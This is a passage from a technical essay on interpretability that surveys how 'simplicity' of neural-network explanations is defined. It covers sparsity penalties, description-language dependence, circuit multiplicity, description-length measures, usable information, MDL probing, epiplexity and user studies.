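Singular learning theory suggests penalising the learning coefficient, which measures a network's effective number of parameters. This would favour functions that many settings of the weights can produce, but it wouldn't necessarily make the weights readable. Suppose a network has two linear layers. Rotating the activations between them, and undoing the rotation in the second layer, leaves the function and the learning coefficient unchanged. But the rotation can turn a weight matrix with mostly zeros into one with none, so a limit on non-zero weights would distinguish between the two networks.

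Some researchers would rather not commit to a definition of simplicity yet. The post *black boxes for low stakes interpretable ai for high stakes* describes work on tensor networks, an architecture meant to make computations easier to analyse, and estimates that they train at most 15% slower than ordinary transformers. It proposes adding constraints for interpretability, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to define simplicity for them. The interpretability company Goodfire's *intentional design* agenda aims to guide training by examining what a network is learning, without building specific preconceptions into it.

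Choosing the strength of the penalty is a problem under any definition of simplicity. *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that a light penalty leaves a network almost as messy as before, while a heavy one badly harms its performance. The post accepts that a researcher might find a useful setting in between by trial and error. Gao and colleagues' small models seem to be such a case, though an expensive one.

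### Whether a penalty needs a better definition

Regularisation can arguably use a cruder definition of simplicity than decomposition can. A decomposition has to find simple structure in whatever form the network has it, whereas a penalty only has to favour one form that people can read, since training can then produce a network of that form. Counting non-zero weights reveals little about a dense network, where almost all of them are non-zero, but Gao and colleagues got much smaller circuits by limiting that count during training. Plumb and colleagues similarly kept linear explanations and changed the networks to suit them.

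A simplicity penalty can be crude, but it still has to favour the right kind of simplicity. In a test with a known curved boundary between two classes, Wu and colleagues found no strength of L1 or L2 penalty that gave both a small decision tree and good predictions. Plumb and colleagues found that these penalties had no effect on how well explanations of the network worked.

The opposite argument is that regularisation needs a stricter definition, because training will lower the penalty even where that doesn't serve the aim. The tree penalty, for example, counts the tree's questions but ignores how often the tree and the network disagree. Suppose a network follows a three-question rule on 90% of inputs and a complicated rule on the rest. If the tree can't learn the complicated rule, pruning may leave only the three questions, and the network then gets the same penalty as one that follows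 the simple rule everywhere. Wu and colleagues measured agreement after training, but the penalty didn't enforce it.

Plumb and colleagues' other penalty rewards explanations that stay the same when the input changes slightly. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) reports that on MNIST the penalty reduced the average difference between nearby explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008, with accuracy still at 99%. But an explanation that never changes can be useless. If the explanation consists of the gradients of the network's scores, dividing every score by 1,000 makes the differences 1,000 times smaller without changing any classification. The result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changes like this.

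When Gao and colleagues replaced the hard limit with a smooth penalty on the number of non-zero weights, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so they had to stop the penalty from rewarding sparsity beyond a certain point. The hard limit avoids this failure but doesn't guarantee readable networks. Some concepts remained spread over several nodes that also did other things, and training on more data generally made circuits larger even as predictions improved.

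Both arguments are right, but about different properties of a definition. A penalty can miss many kinds of simple network, as long as complicated networks can't easily satisfy it. Decomposition also has to guard against false simplicity, as the lookup table in parameter decomposition showed, but researchers can compare a decomposition with the original network. Regularisation changes the network itself, so they have no such reference and need to judge the result by something they didn't optimise. Plumb and colleagues counted users' steps, and Gao and colleagues spent about a day examining each of three circuits by hand.

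### Explaining a different model

Regularisation explains a specially trained network rather than the one people already use. This is a drawback unless they are willing to switch to the regularised network. Wu and colleagues' medical models could replace ordinary ones, since they take little more computation to train. *black boxes for low stakes interpretable ai for high stakes* argues that even a tenfold loss of efficiency would be acceptable for small, specialised models in fields such as medicine, if people could understand them completely.

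A loss of 100 to 1,000 times is harder to accept, and Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to replace the most capable language models. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls having to train a new model a downside, which the team accepts because the approach produces such clean circuits.

Their main reply to the objection is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at each layer. Training rewards the pair for predicting well when one model starts a computation and the other finishes it. In one test, they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end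 in a colon had a weaker effect.

These preliminary tests show that a change found in the sparse model can steer the dense one, but not that both models compute the answer in the same way. Gao and colleagues also found that the long lists that caused errors in their sparse model caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This makes a shared mechanism more plausible, though different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs.

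## How the choice of description language changes the answer

Every method so far counts something, such as active features, rank-one pieces or non-zero weights. The objection is that a description's length depends on the language it is written in. The count depends on what the researcher treats as one unit, and a different choice of units can reverse the ranking of two explanations.

Logic gates give a small example. AND outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. NOT turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. The table shows the fewest operations needed to build AND and XOR from each of two sets of primitives, the operations a language provides ready-made.

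| | With AND, OR and NOT | With XOR and OR |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | 1 operation | 3 operations: (a XOR b) XOR (a OR b) |
| a XOR b | 4 operations: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b) | 1 operation |

A researcher who ranks components by number of operations would call an AND component simpler in the first language and an XOR component simpler in the second, although neither component has changed.

A researcher could choose the language that matches the network's own operations, but the answer would then vary with the architecture. A standard artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a function that never decreases, so a single neuron can compute AND or OR but not XOR, which favours the first language. But a single neuron with a wave-shaped function could also compute XOR. And a researcher who describes everything in the network's own operations ends up with the neuron-by-neuron account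 that Braun and colleagues found needlessly long.

### Grue and the privileged vocabulary

Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald found to be green before t is therefore also grue. At t, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined after t.

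Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words we start with. In our language, the definition of "grue" mentions a time. Goodman replied by adding "bleen", which swaps the two colours. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Goodman's own solution was to prefer words that people have often used in past predictions, which depends on the history of a language and not on length.

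David Lewis met the same difficulty in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). On his account, the laws of nature belong to the true system of statements that best balances simplicity against strength, or how much the system tells us. But we could invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where some elaborate system holds, and to nothing elsewhere. "Everything is F" would then be as strong as the whole system, but only one short sentence. Lewis therefore required the system's basic words to refer to perfectly natural properties, the ones that make things genuinely alike, and he looked to physics to identify them.

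Interpretability has its own version of F. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that any network is trivially a causal model with a single hidden variable, whose value is the network's output. Lewis's remedy is harder to apply here because no science has yet identified the natural properties of a neural network. Researchers who hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find a network's "true features" were in effect hoping for a vocabulary of natural properties.

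### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Defenders of description length can cite the invariance theorem, which limits how much the choice of language matters. The length of an object's shortest program changes by at most a constant c between two suitable general-purpose languages. So if one explanation is shorter than another by D bits in the first language, it is shorter by at least D − 2c bits in the second, and the ranking stays the same whenever D is more than 2c.

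That is little help with a single circuit. Suppose c is 8,000 bits (1,000 bytes), which would be very compact for a translator. The theorem then guarantees that two descriptions keep their ranking only if their lengths differ by more than 16,000 bits. Gao and colleagues' quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and specifying which of the 132 possible directed edges are present takes about 45 bits. Two rival accounts of that circuit could easily differ by a few dozen bits, and the theorem doesn't determine which is shorter.

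More data can make the constant negligible, but only when one explanation predicts better than the other. If the better one gains one bit on its rival every thousand tokens, its lead reaches 16,000 bits after 16 million tokens. More data doesn't widen the gap between two equally accurate explanations, and these are the cases where researchers need a simplicity criterion. The theorem is more useful for comparing explanations of whole language models, whose lengths may differ by millions of bits.

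The invariance theorem also doesn't cover most of the criteria that researchers use. It limits the difference in description length between two languages to a constant, because a programmer can define a missing operation once and then reuse it by name. A count of gates or features includes the full construction every time the operation is used. Checking whether an odd number of n inputs are 1 takes n − 1 operations if XOR is a primitive, and 4(n − 1) if each XOR has to be built from AND, OR and NOT. For 1,000 inputs that is 999 operations against 3,996, and the gap grows with n.

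### Many perfect explanations of one network

The choice of description language matters more because a network can have many accurate explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR. The network was small enough to check every circuit, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

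Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The list of possible algorithms depended on the description language. They built formulas from AND, OR and negation, which gave them 56 ways to write XOR at a depth of three or less. If XOR had been a primitive, the shortest formula would have had no intermediate steps to look for.

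Larger networks were more ambiguous. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Networks that have to use their neurons efficiently may therefore allow fewer competing explanations. But the last few layers of a much larger network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

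Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. A code can always break ties, but it can be designed to favour any reading. Sixteen bits are enough to number all 45,543 readings. If a sender instead renames one reading 0 and puts a 1 in front of all the other numbers, that reading takes 1 bit and the others take 17. This code is contrived, but it shows that a small change to a code can change which reading has the shortest description.

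Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found similar ambiguity in three language models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to his enemy, Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and measured the effect of replacing the activations in each of their 4,096 subsets with activations from the first step alone. In one model, four neurons were enough to change "Scar" to "Simba", but at least four different sets of four did so, so a preference for the fewest neurons leaves a tie.

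Those sets shared two neurons, but others shared none. Among the questions where changing all 12 neurons flipped the model's preference, two subsets that shared no neurons could each flip it in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. This happened mostly when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some results.

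### Causal abstraction without linearity

To match a network to an algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, which translates the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Most researchers allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens when the map can be arbitrarily complicated.

They prove that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves that task. The proof assumes a countable set of inputs and a network with room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. It also assumes that, at every layer, the activations still determine the input and some setting of them can produce each possible output. Roughly, the map can then run the algorithm and set the activations so that the network gives the required answer.

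Sutter and colleagues checked whether gradient descent could find such maps. One task was to complete a sentence that introduces two people and then has one of them give something to the other. The algorithm stores whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the recipient accordingly. They tested an alignment by copying the supposed variable from one sentence into another and checking whether the output changed as the algorithm predicts. Non-linear maps passed this test perfectly on language models with random weights, which can't do the task. On a simpler task, the maps scored over 80% with a small random network.

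A map that Sutter and colleagues trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. One algorithm for the simpler task did no better than about 50% with any map, which they attribute to the maps' limited capacity.

Restricting the map to be linear serves as a simplicity criterion here. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction, noting that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Researchers had found one in small recurrent networks, and perhaps in a model of the board game Othello. Sutter and colleagues, however, read the wider literature as strong evidence that some concepts are non-linear.

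A researcher could allow complicated maps but count their bits as part of the explanation. The results suggest this count would be informative. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps of one or two layers worked only after the model had learned more. The linear map's success roughly tracked the model's. Sutter and colleagues found it intuitive to take this as support for linearity but couldn't justify that formally, and they see no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. The number of bits would also depend on the code used to describe the maps.

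### Features as words

Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find canonical features, meaning ones that are unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They illustrated the difficulty with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary for this network can have six entries, one for each colour and each shape, or nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

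The nine-entry dictionary has one active feature per input instead of two, but the six-entry dictionary is smaller. If all combinations are equally common and the receiver knows that every input has one colour and one shape, the message takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, with either dictionary. Which dictionary is simpler therefore depends on which of these three reasonable measures we use, even before we decide whether to count the bits in the dictionary.

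Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in a large dictionary. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. A language model given descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so these parts miss much of what the large dictionary contains.

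### When two explanations are equivalent

Two descriptions that look different may be the same explanation. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To test two networks, they create variants of each by changing parts that don't affect the task, then compare the activations. The score is near 1 if a network's variants resemble the other network as much as they resemble their own original, and near 0 if they always resemble their own original more.

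They tried this on transformers built by hand to check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six known algorithms, four that sort the numbers and two that count them. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. When the task was to complete a sentence with the right name, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the families. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

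The method's answer still depends on the description language. Sun and Toneva show that equivalence is meaningless without a fixed level of abstraction, and they compare activations only up to a linear transformation, which again assumes linearity. Once those choices are stated, though, researchers can use the method to ask whether two explanations differ in substance.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found many circuits that differed only superficially. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using tokens of different frequencies. Common and rare tokens gave circuits with different edges, but each circuit also worked on the other tokens. In every model except the smallest, the edges that most circuits shared were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the researchers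 trained small transformers to follow two different rules, and their tests correctly detected the difference.

The result may not hold generally. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices an analyst could reasonably make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Separate networks can also behave identically but use different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that track whether a sequence contains an odd number of 1s. All were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

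### Whether reasonable criteria agree

A defender can accept all this and still expect the main criteria to agree on real networks. A code can rename a favourite explanation "0" to make it short, but nobody uses codes like that, and a network with strong regularities might have a short description in any language a researcher would choose.

A method's results can be stable across dictionaries, models and stages of training. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's dictionary instead of on GPT-2's activations, yet its features were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of comparable size. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across stages of training and model sizes while the components implementing it changed. But none of these studies changed the definition of simplicity, so they don't show that another criterion would have led to the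 same explanation.

Direct comparisons of criteria are rarer, and their results are less consistent. Bushnaq and colleagues ranked methods by three counts of active parts and got the same order each time, though all three counts were versions of sparsity. Gao and colleagues found that the models with the smallest circuits were generally not the ones whose activations were easiest to replace with two values.

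A fair test would keep the network and the standard of faithfulness fixed and vary only the simplicity criterion. Networks like those of Méloux and colleagues would suit a first test, because researchers can list every explanation that meets that standard. Before looking at the list, they could write down several criteria with different origins, such as the number of parts, the length in each of the two gate languages and the length of a program in an ordinary programming language. They could then check how often the same explanation ranks first under different criteria. The criteria might agree merely because they all favour small circuits, so the comparison should include explanations of equal size.

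The standard of faithfulness also needs to be chosen carefully. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions changed almost nothing. If we had tested only with zeros, we would have concluded that those neurons carried information about the question. Alignments should also work on new inputs and fail on random networks.

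If two criteria chose different explanations, the tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues could help establish whether those explanations describe different computations or the same computation in different words. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that the network has a structure that any sensible language captures briefly, or that the people who devised the criteria share habits of description that other readers may not have.

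## Simplicity for a particular reader

The shortest explanation might not be the easiest for a particular person to use, even if every sensible code ranked explanations in the same order. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) mention a case where doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones. They take this as a sign that measures such as tree size don't fully capture what makes a model interpretable.

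### The specialist who wanted a longer tree

*Selected techniques for data mining in medicine* (Lavrac, 1999) describes a case from an earlier study, in which a program called ASSISTANT learned decision trees for the early diagnosis of rheumatic diseases. The program then pruned unreliable branches so that the trees would do better on new patients. The pruned trees were significantly more accurate than medical experts, but a specialist who reviewed them found many of them "unnatural" and complained that they didn't give enough information. The researchers explained why the trees were so short and encouraged the specialist to put back some of the missing parts. The specialist preferred the larger trees, even though they were less accurate.

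The direct evidence is therefore one specialist's opinion. But Lavrac also reports that physicians often dislike pruned trees because the trees consider too few facts about the patient. An expert made the same complaint about short if-then rules for the same diseases, and was only slightly happier when the program could also use groupings of symptoms that a specialist had suggested.

Physicians did like the explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which uses every available fact. It gives each fact a score in bits,

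log₂ P(diagnosis | fact) − log₂ P(diagnosis),

and adds up the scores for and against each diagnosis. For example, a symptom that raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 40% counts as 2 bits in favour. A record with 16 entries produces an explanation with 16 lines, where a pruned tree might ask three questions. Physicians thought this was close to how they make a diagnosis themselves.

The specialist may have preferred the larger trees without understanding them any better. But someone who wants to check a tree against their own knowledge can't do much with one that leaves out most of what they know. The number of nodes doesn't measure how useful a tree is for that check.

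### Splitting the cost in two

Gauderis and colleagues have the most developed formal treatment of this problem. They describe a network as a diagram in which each box is a component with some behaviour, such as multiplying its input by a certain matrix, and wires connect outputs to inputs. A reader has a rule for translating these behaviours into human terms, and explains the network by translating each box and combining the results along the wires. The translation must be detailed enough to reconstruct each box's behaviour within a set tolerance, which rules out describing every box as "a mathematical function".

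They then define the compositional description length as

structural cost + interpretation cost.

The structural cost is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and the behaviour of each box, so it depends only on the decomposition. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to describe the translation rule for those boxes. It depends on the reader, and is higher when the boxes do things that are far from the reader's existing concepts. (Gauderis and colleagues call the two costs representation complexity and interpretation complexity.)

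Their example of structural cost is a linear classifier that uses 64 input features to identify one of two animals and one of two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits, and each box or wire takes 16. As a single matrix, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. A version in which the animal and colour parts share a four-number bottleneck takes 1,824 bits. If the colour part doesn't need the bottleneck, cutting that connection removes eight weights and a wire, reducing the total to 1,744 bits. The cut also lets a reader explain colours without mentioning animals.

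Under the same code, a researcher could shorten the description further, to 1,136 bits, by multiplying the bottleneck and the animal part into one matrix, which is possible because every step is linear. The outputs would stay the same, but the explanation would no longer mention the bottleneck. That would probably suit a reader who only wants to know which features indicate which animal, but not one who wants to know how the network works.

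### The parsimony criterion

Suppose a researcher restructures a network without changing its behaviour. By the parsimony criterion, the new version has a compositional description length no greater than the old one if and only if

saving in structural cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost.

Take two decision trees that give every patient the same diagnosis. The longer one includes some redundant tests that a doctor would expect to see. Leaving them out saves 100 bits of structure, but the doctor then has to work out why the tree ignores familiar signs. With made-up interpretation costs for two doctors, the comparison could go either way:

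| | Longer tree, either doctor | Shorter tree, first doctor | Shorter tree, second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural cost | 400 bits | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Interpretation cost | 150 bits | 220 bits | 280 bits |
| Total | 550 bits | 520 bits | 580 bits |

Interpreting the shorter tree takes 70 more bits for the first doctor and 130 more for the second, so only the first is better off with it. The rheumatology specialist may have been in the second doctor's position, but pruning also changed the diagnoses in that case, so the criterion doesn't strictly apply.

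### What the bound guarantees

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the compositional description length is an upper bound on the length of the explanation itself. Anyone who has the wiring, the boxes and the translation rule can work out the explanation, so describing those three things is one way to describe the explanation. The shortest description can't be longer than that, apart from a fixed number of bits for the instruction to combine the three.

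Lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the quantity it bounds. On a strict reading of the definitions, restructuring can't shorten the explanation, because the reader's rule produces the explanation from the behaviour of the whole network, and restructuring changes neither the rule nor that behaviour. The researcher only finds an easier way to reach the same explanation.

In practice, Gauderis and colleagues relax both conditions. The reader's rule may cover only some components, and the restructured network may differ slightly from the original. The explanation can then change, and it could grow from, for example, 350 to 380 bits while the bound falls from 550 to 520. The bound can also be very loose. At 8 bits per weight, a small language model with 67 million weights takes over 500 million bits, so the bound is almost uninformative about an explanation a few pages long.

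A defender could reply that readers have to work through the parts anyway, so the total is worth reducing for its own sake. That seems right to me, but it makes the interpretation cost essential, and researchers know least about that part. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that most successful work has reduced the structural cost, because restructuring a model is more tractable than matching its parts to human concepts.

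### Explanatory optimism

The case for reducing structural cost alone rests on the idea that the regularities a model uses to solve a task often match the concepts people use to understand it. Gauderis and colleagues take a version of this idea, called the weak principle of explanatory optimism, from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. It is the conjecture that people can understand most of an intelligent system's important behaviour if the explanatory knowledge implicit in the system falls within some class of complexity.

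The conjecture is hard to refute because it doesn't specify the class, so a defender can always say that an incomprehensible system falls outside the class. It also concerns whether people can understand something at all, so someone could accept it and still doubt that the shorter of two understandable decompositions is easier to understand.

Gauderis and colleagues close this gap by choosing a comonotonic code, which means that whenever one decomposition is at least as short as another, it is also at least as easy to interpret. Every restructuring that shortens the decomposition then meets the parsimony criterion, because it can't make the decomposition harder to interpret.

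This guarantee nearly restates its assumption that the code is comonotonic, meaning that structural and human simplicity put decompositions in the same order. The assumption is also stronger than the criterion needs, since the criterion allows interpretation effort to rise by as much as the structural count falls. To confirm that a code is comonotonic, a researcher would have to compare interpretation effort, which the structural count was supposed to make unnecessary. Readers who disagree about which of two decompositions is easier would also need different codes, as when a specialist finds the longer tree easier and a student finds the shorter one easier.

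Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. If it fails for some network, they argue, compression with a comonotonic code will fail too, and that failure will show that the parts have no simpler interpretation. This follows if the code is comonotonic and the researcher has tried every decomposition. A real search covers only some of them, so a failure may just mean that the search was poor. Most codes that researchers use are not known to be comonotonic, and Gauderis and colleagues note that the 8-bits-per-weight code in the classifier example is not.

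Citing *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019), they suggest that anyone reluctant to believe in explanatory optimism can instead treat the preference for certain structures as a hope, which statisticians express with a "luckiness function". If the hope is wrong, the code is inefficient, but its worst-case guarantees still hold. For example, a code can start with one bit that indicates whether a special code for sparse networks or an ordinary code follows. The sender may save thousands of bits if the network is sparse, and loses only one if it isn't.

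That is a good reason to use such a code for compression, but limiting the length of a message doesn't ensure that the reader can understand it. A network could turn out to be sparse, as hoped, and still have components that match no human concept. Its description would then be short, but nobody would understand it.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Gauderis and colleagues concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computation, which makes them a poor model of people. Other researchers have built a limit on computation into their measures.

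Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. By Claude Shannon's standard measure, the encrypted messages contain a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. For anyone else they are almost useless. Xu and colleagues therefore start with a set V of the prediction methods that a particular observer can use. The remaining uncertainty about Y, for an observer who sees X, is

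H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any method f in V achieves,

and the usable information is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

Suppose X consists of two fair coin tosses, a and b, and Y is 1 if exactly one of them is heads. If V contains every possible function, X provides 1 bit of usable information about Y, the same as Shannon's measure. If V contains only methods that add up a weighted score for each toss and convert the total into a probability, X provides 0 bits, because neither toss alone makes either value of Y more likely. If someone computes a XOR b and adds it to X, these methods can also use the full bit.

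By Shannon's measure, processing data can never increase the information it contains about something else. Usable information can increase, which helps explain how interpretability is possible. An explanation computed from a network's weights contains nothing that the weights didn't already determine, but a person may be able to use much more of the information in the explanation than in the weights.

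An explanation can also make a reader's prediction worse in an individual case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when a model would predict better by ignoring the input. If a reader gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 without an explanation and 1/8 with it, the explanation scores −2 bits.

V is hard to choose for a human reader because nobody has a list of the prediction methods that a rheumatologist, for example, can carry out. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that the amount of information a learner can use depends on its built-in biases as well as on how complicated its methods can be. Xu and colleagues regard the need to state such assumptions as "a feature instead of a bug". They also show that V can't be too large if estimates from limited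 data are to be reliable, while a V that is too small may miss the relationship altogether.

### The effort of learning

Usable information assumes that the observer already knows the best method in V, however hard it is to find. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) also count the effort of finding it. They wanted to improve on probes, small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. Researchers usually use a probe's accuracy to judge whether the activations represent the property, but a probe can also reach high accuracy by memorising the answers.

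Voita and Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a two-part code, sending the probe's weights and then the corrections, or an online code. In the online code, she sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both of them train identical probes on those. She uses the probe to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels take few bits.

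They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with real part-of-speech tags and with a control task that assigns each word a random tag. At the lowest layer, where the activations don't depend on context, the probe's accuracy was higher for the random tags:

| | Real tags | Random tags |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Two-part code | 163,000 bits | 267,000 bits |
| Online code | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |

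The probe could learn the random tags, but it needed more neurons than for the real ones. Training with the two-part code removed unnecessary neurons from the probe's two hidden layers, which started with 1,000 each, leaving 33 and 49 for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. At this layer, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

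This is good evidence that description length measures something that accuracy doesn't, and that the result doesn't depend much on the probe's details. But all ten probes were small neural networks of the same general kind. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which still uses MDL probes, defines code length relative to a chosen class of models. A person belongs to a different class, and may learn a pattern from one example when a probe needs thousands, or never notice a pattern that a probe learns immediately.

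### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply a time limit to the two-part code itself. Among all programs P that run within the limit T, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + average of log₂ 1/P(X),

where |P| is the program's length and X is the data. They then report the two terms separately. The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the observer can learn. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which is whatever still looks random to that observer.

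A secure random-number generator can turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time can describe the output with a short program and the seed. An observer with a realistic time limit can't distinguish the output from coin tosses, so for them it has almost a million bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity.

A time limit can also make the best program longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a few simple rules determine how patterns of cells on a grid develop. An observer with unlimited time can run the rules, but one with less time does better by learning which shapes recur and how they move and interact, which takes a longer program than the rules. So a limited reader who prefers a longer explanation isn't necessarily making a mistake. The rheumatology specialist might be an example, although prior knowledge was probably a more important limit than time.

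Finzi and colleagues can represent prior knowledge by giving the program some text or a trained model in advance and measuring only what it still has to learn. For the specialist, that would mean giving the program medical knowledge in a form it can use.

Nobody can search every program, so they train neural networks instead. Their simpler estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per token over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. Voita and Titov subtract in nearly the same way to find how much of the online code is due to the probe. A more rigorous method, which adds up the differences between a teacher network and a student, usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

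Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for choosing training data, where more learnable structure is better. Someone reading an explanation might want less to learn, so epiplexity doesn't yet measure how simple an explanation is. Gauderis and colleagues mention it only as a direction for future work.

### What each measure leaves to the researcher

All of these measures describe the reader more explicitly than a count of features or weights does, but the researcher still has to supply the description:

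| Measure | What the researcher has to fix |
|---|---|
| Compositional description length | A code for wiring and components, a measure of error with a tolerance, and the reader's interpretation costs |
| Usable information | The property to predict, the data, and the set of methods the reader can use |
| MDL probing | The labels, the type of probe, and either a prior over its weights or its starting point, training procedure and batch sizes |
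| Epiplexity | The data, a programming language and a time limit, or in practice a type of network, a training method and a compute budget |

Specifying the reader may not be enough either, because the same people can find different things simple on different tasks. When Lage and colleagues searched for decision trees whose predictions machine learning researchers could work out quickly, they ended up with trees that had the fewest nodes and shortest paths on a mushroom dataset, but the fewest features on an income dataset.

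## Rewarding explanations for being useful

If what counts as simple depends on the reader and the task, a researcher could stop measuring simplicity and test explanations on readers directly. An explainer produces an explanation e, a reader uses it on some tasks, and the explainer's reward is the reader's average score:

R(e) = E[score(reader, e, task)],

where E is the average over tasks. The formula doesn't mention features, rank or bits, but someone has to supply five things before it gives a number:

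- a reader, who may be a person, an existing model or a model trained for the purpose
- tasks, such as predicting what the network will do on a new input
- a scoring rule, such as accuracy or speed
- a format for the explanation, such as a paragraph of English or a list of 16 concepts
- a budget for the explanation's length and the reader's time or computation

Without a budget, a reader could accept the network's weights as the explanation and run them. The score also needs a baseline, because a reader who gets 90% of the answers right both with and without the explanation has gained nothing from it.

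### People as readers

In MDL, choosing a code for models amounts to choosing a prior over them. Lage and colleagues tried to learn that prior from people instead. They gave participants a decision tree and some inputs, and asked what the tree would predict. A tree's score was a fixed time limit minus the average time people took to answer.

User studies are expensive, so Lage and colleagues first trained hundreds of trees and kept only those above an accuracy threshold. They tested one tree at a time, using a statistical model after each test to estimate how quickly people would read the untested trees. They then chose a tree that looked promising or whose estimate was very uncertain. Each search ran for ten rounds of eight questions, with seven machine learning researchers on a dataset about incomes and nine on one about mushrooms. Response times fell to about the same level as for the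 trees that scored best on standard measures such as size, but with so few people the differences were not statistically significant.

The simulations by Lage and colleagues are stronger evidence for asking people. The researchers treated one measure, such as the number of nodes, as what readers cared about, and then optimised a different one. The best tree by one measure sometimes ranked very low by another. Computing the right measure on a few inputs could work better than computing the wrong one precisely, which suggests that even a small, noisy user study can be more useful than an exact proxy.

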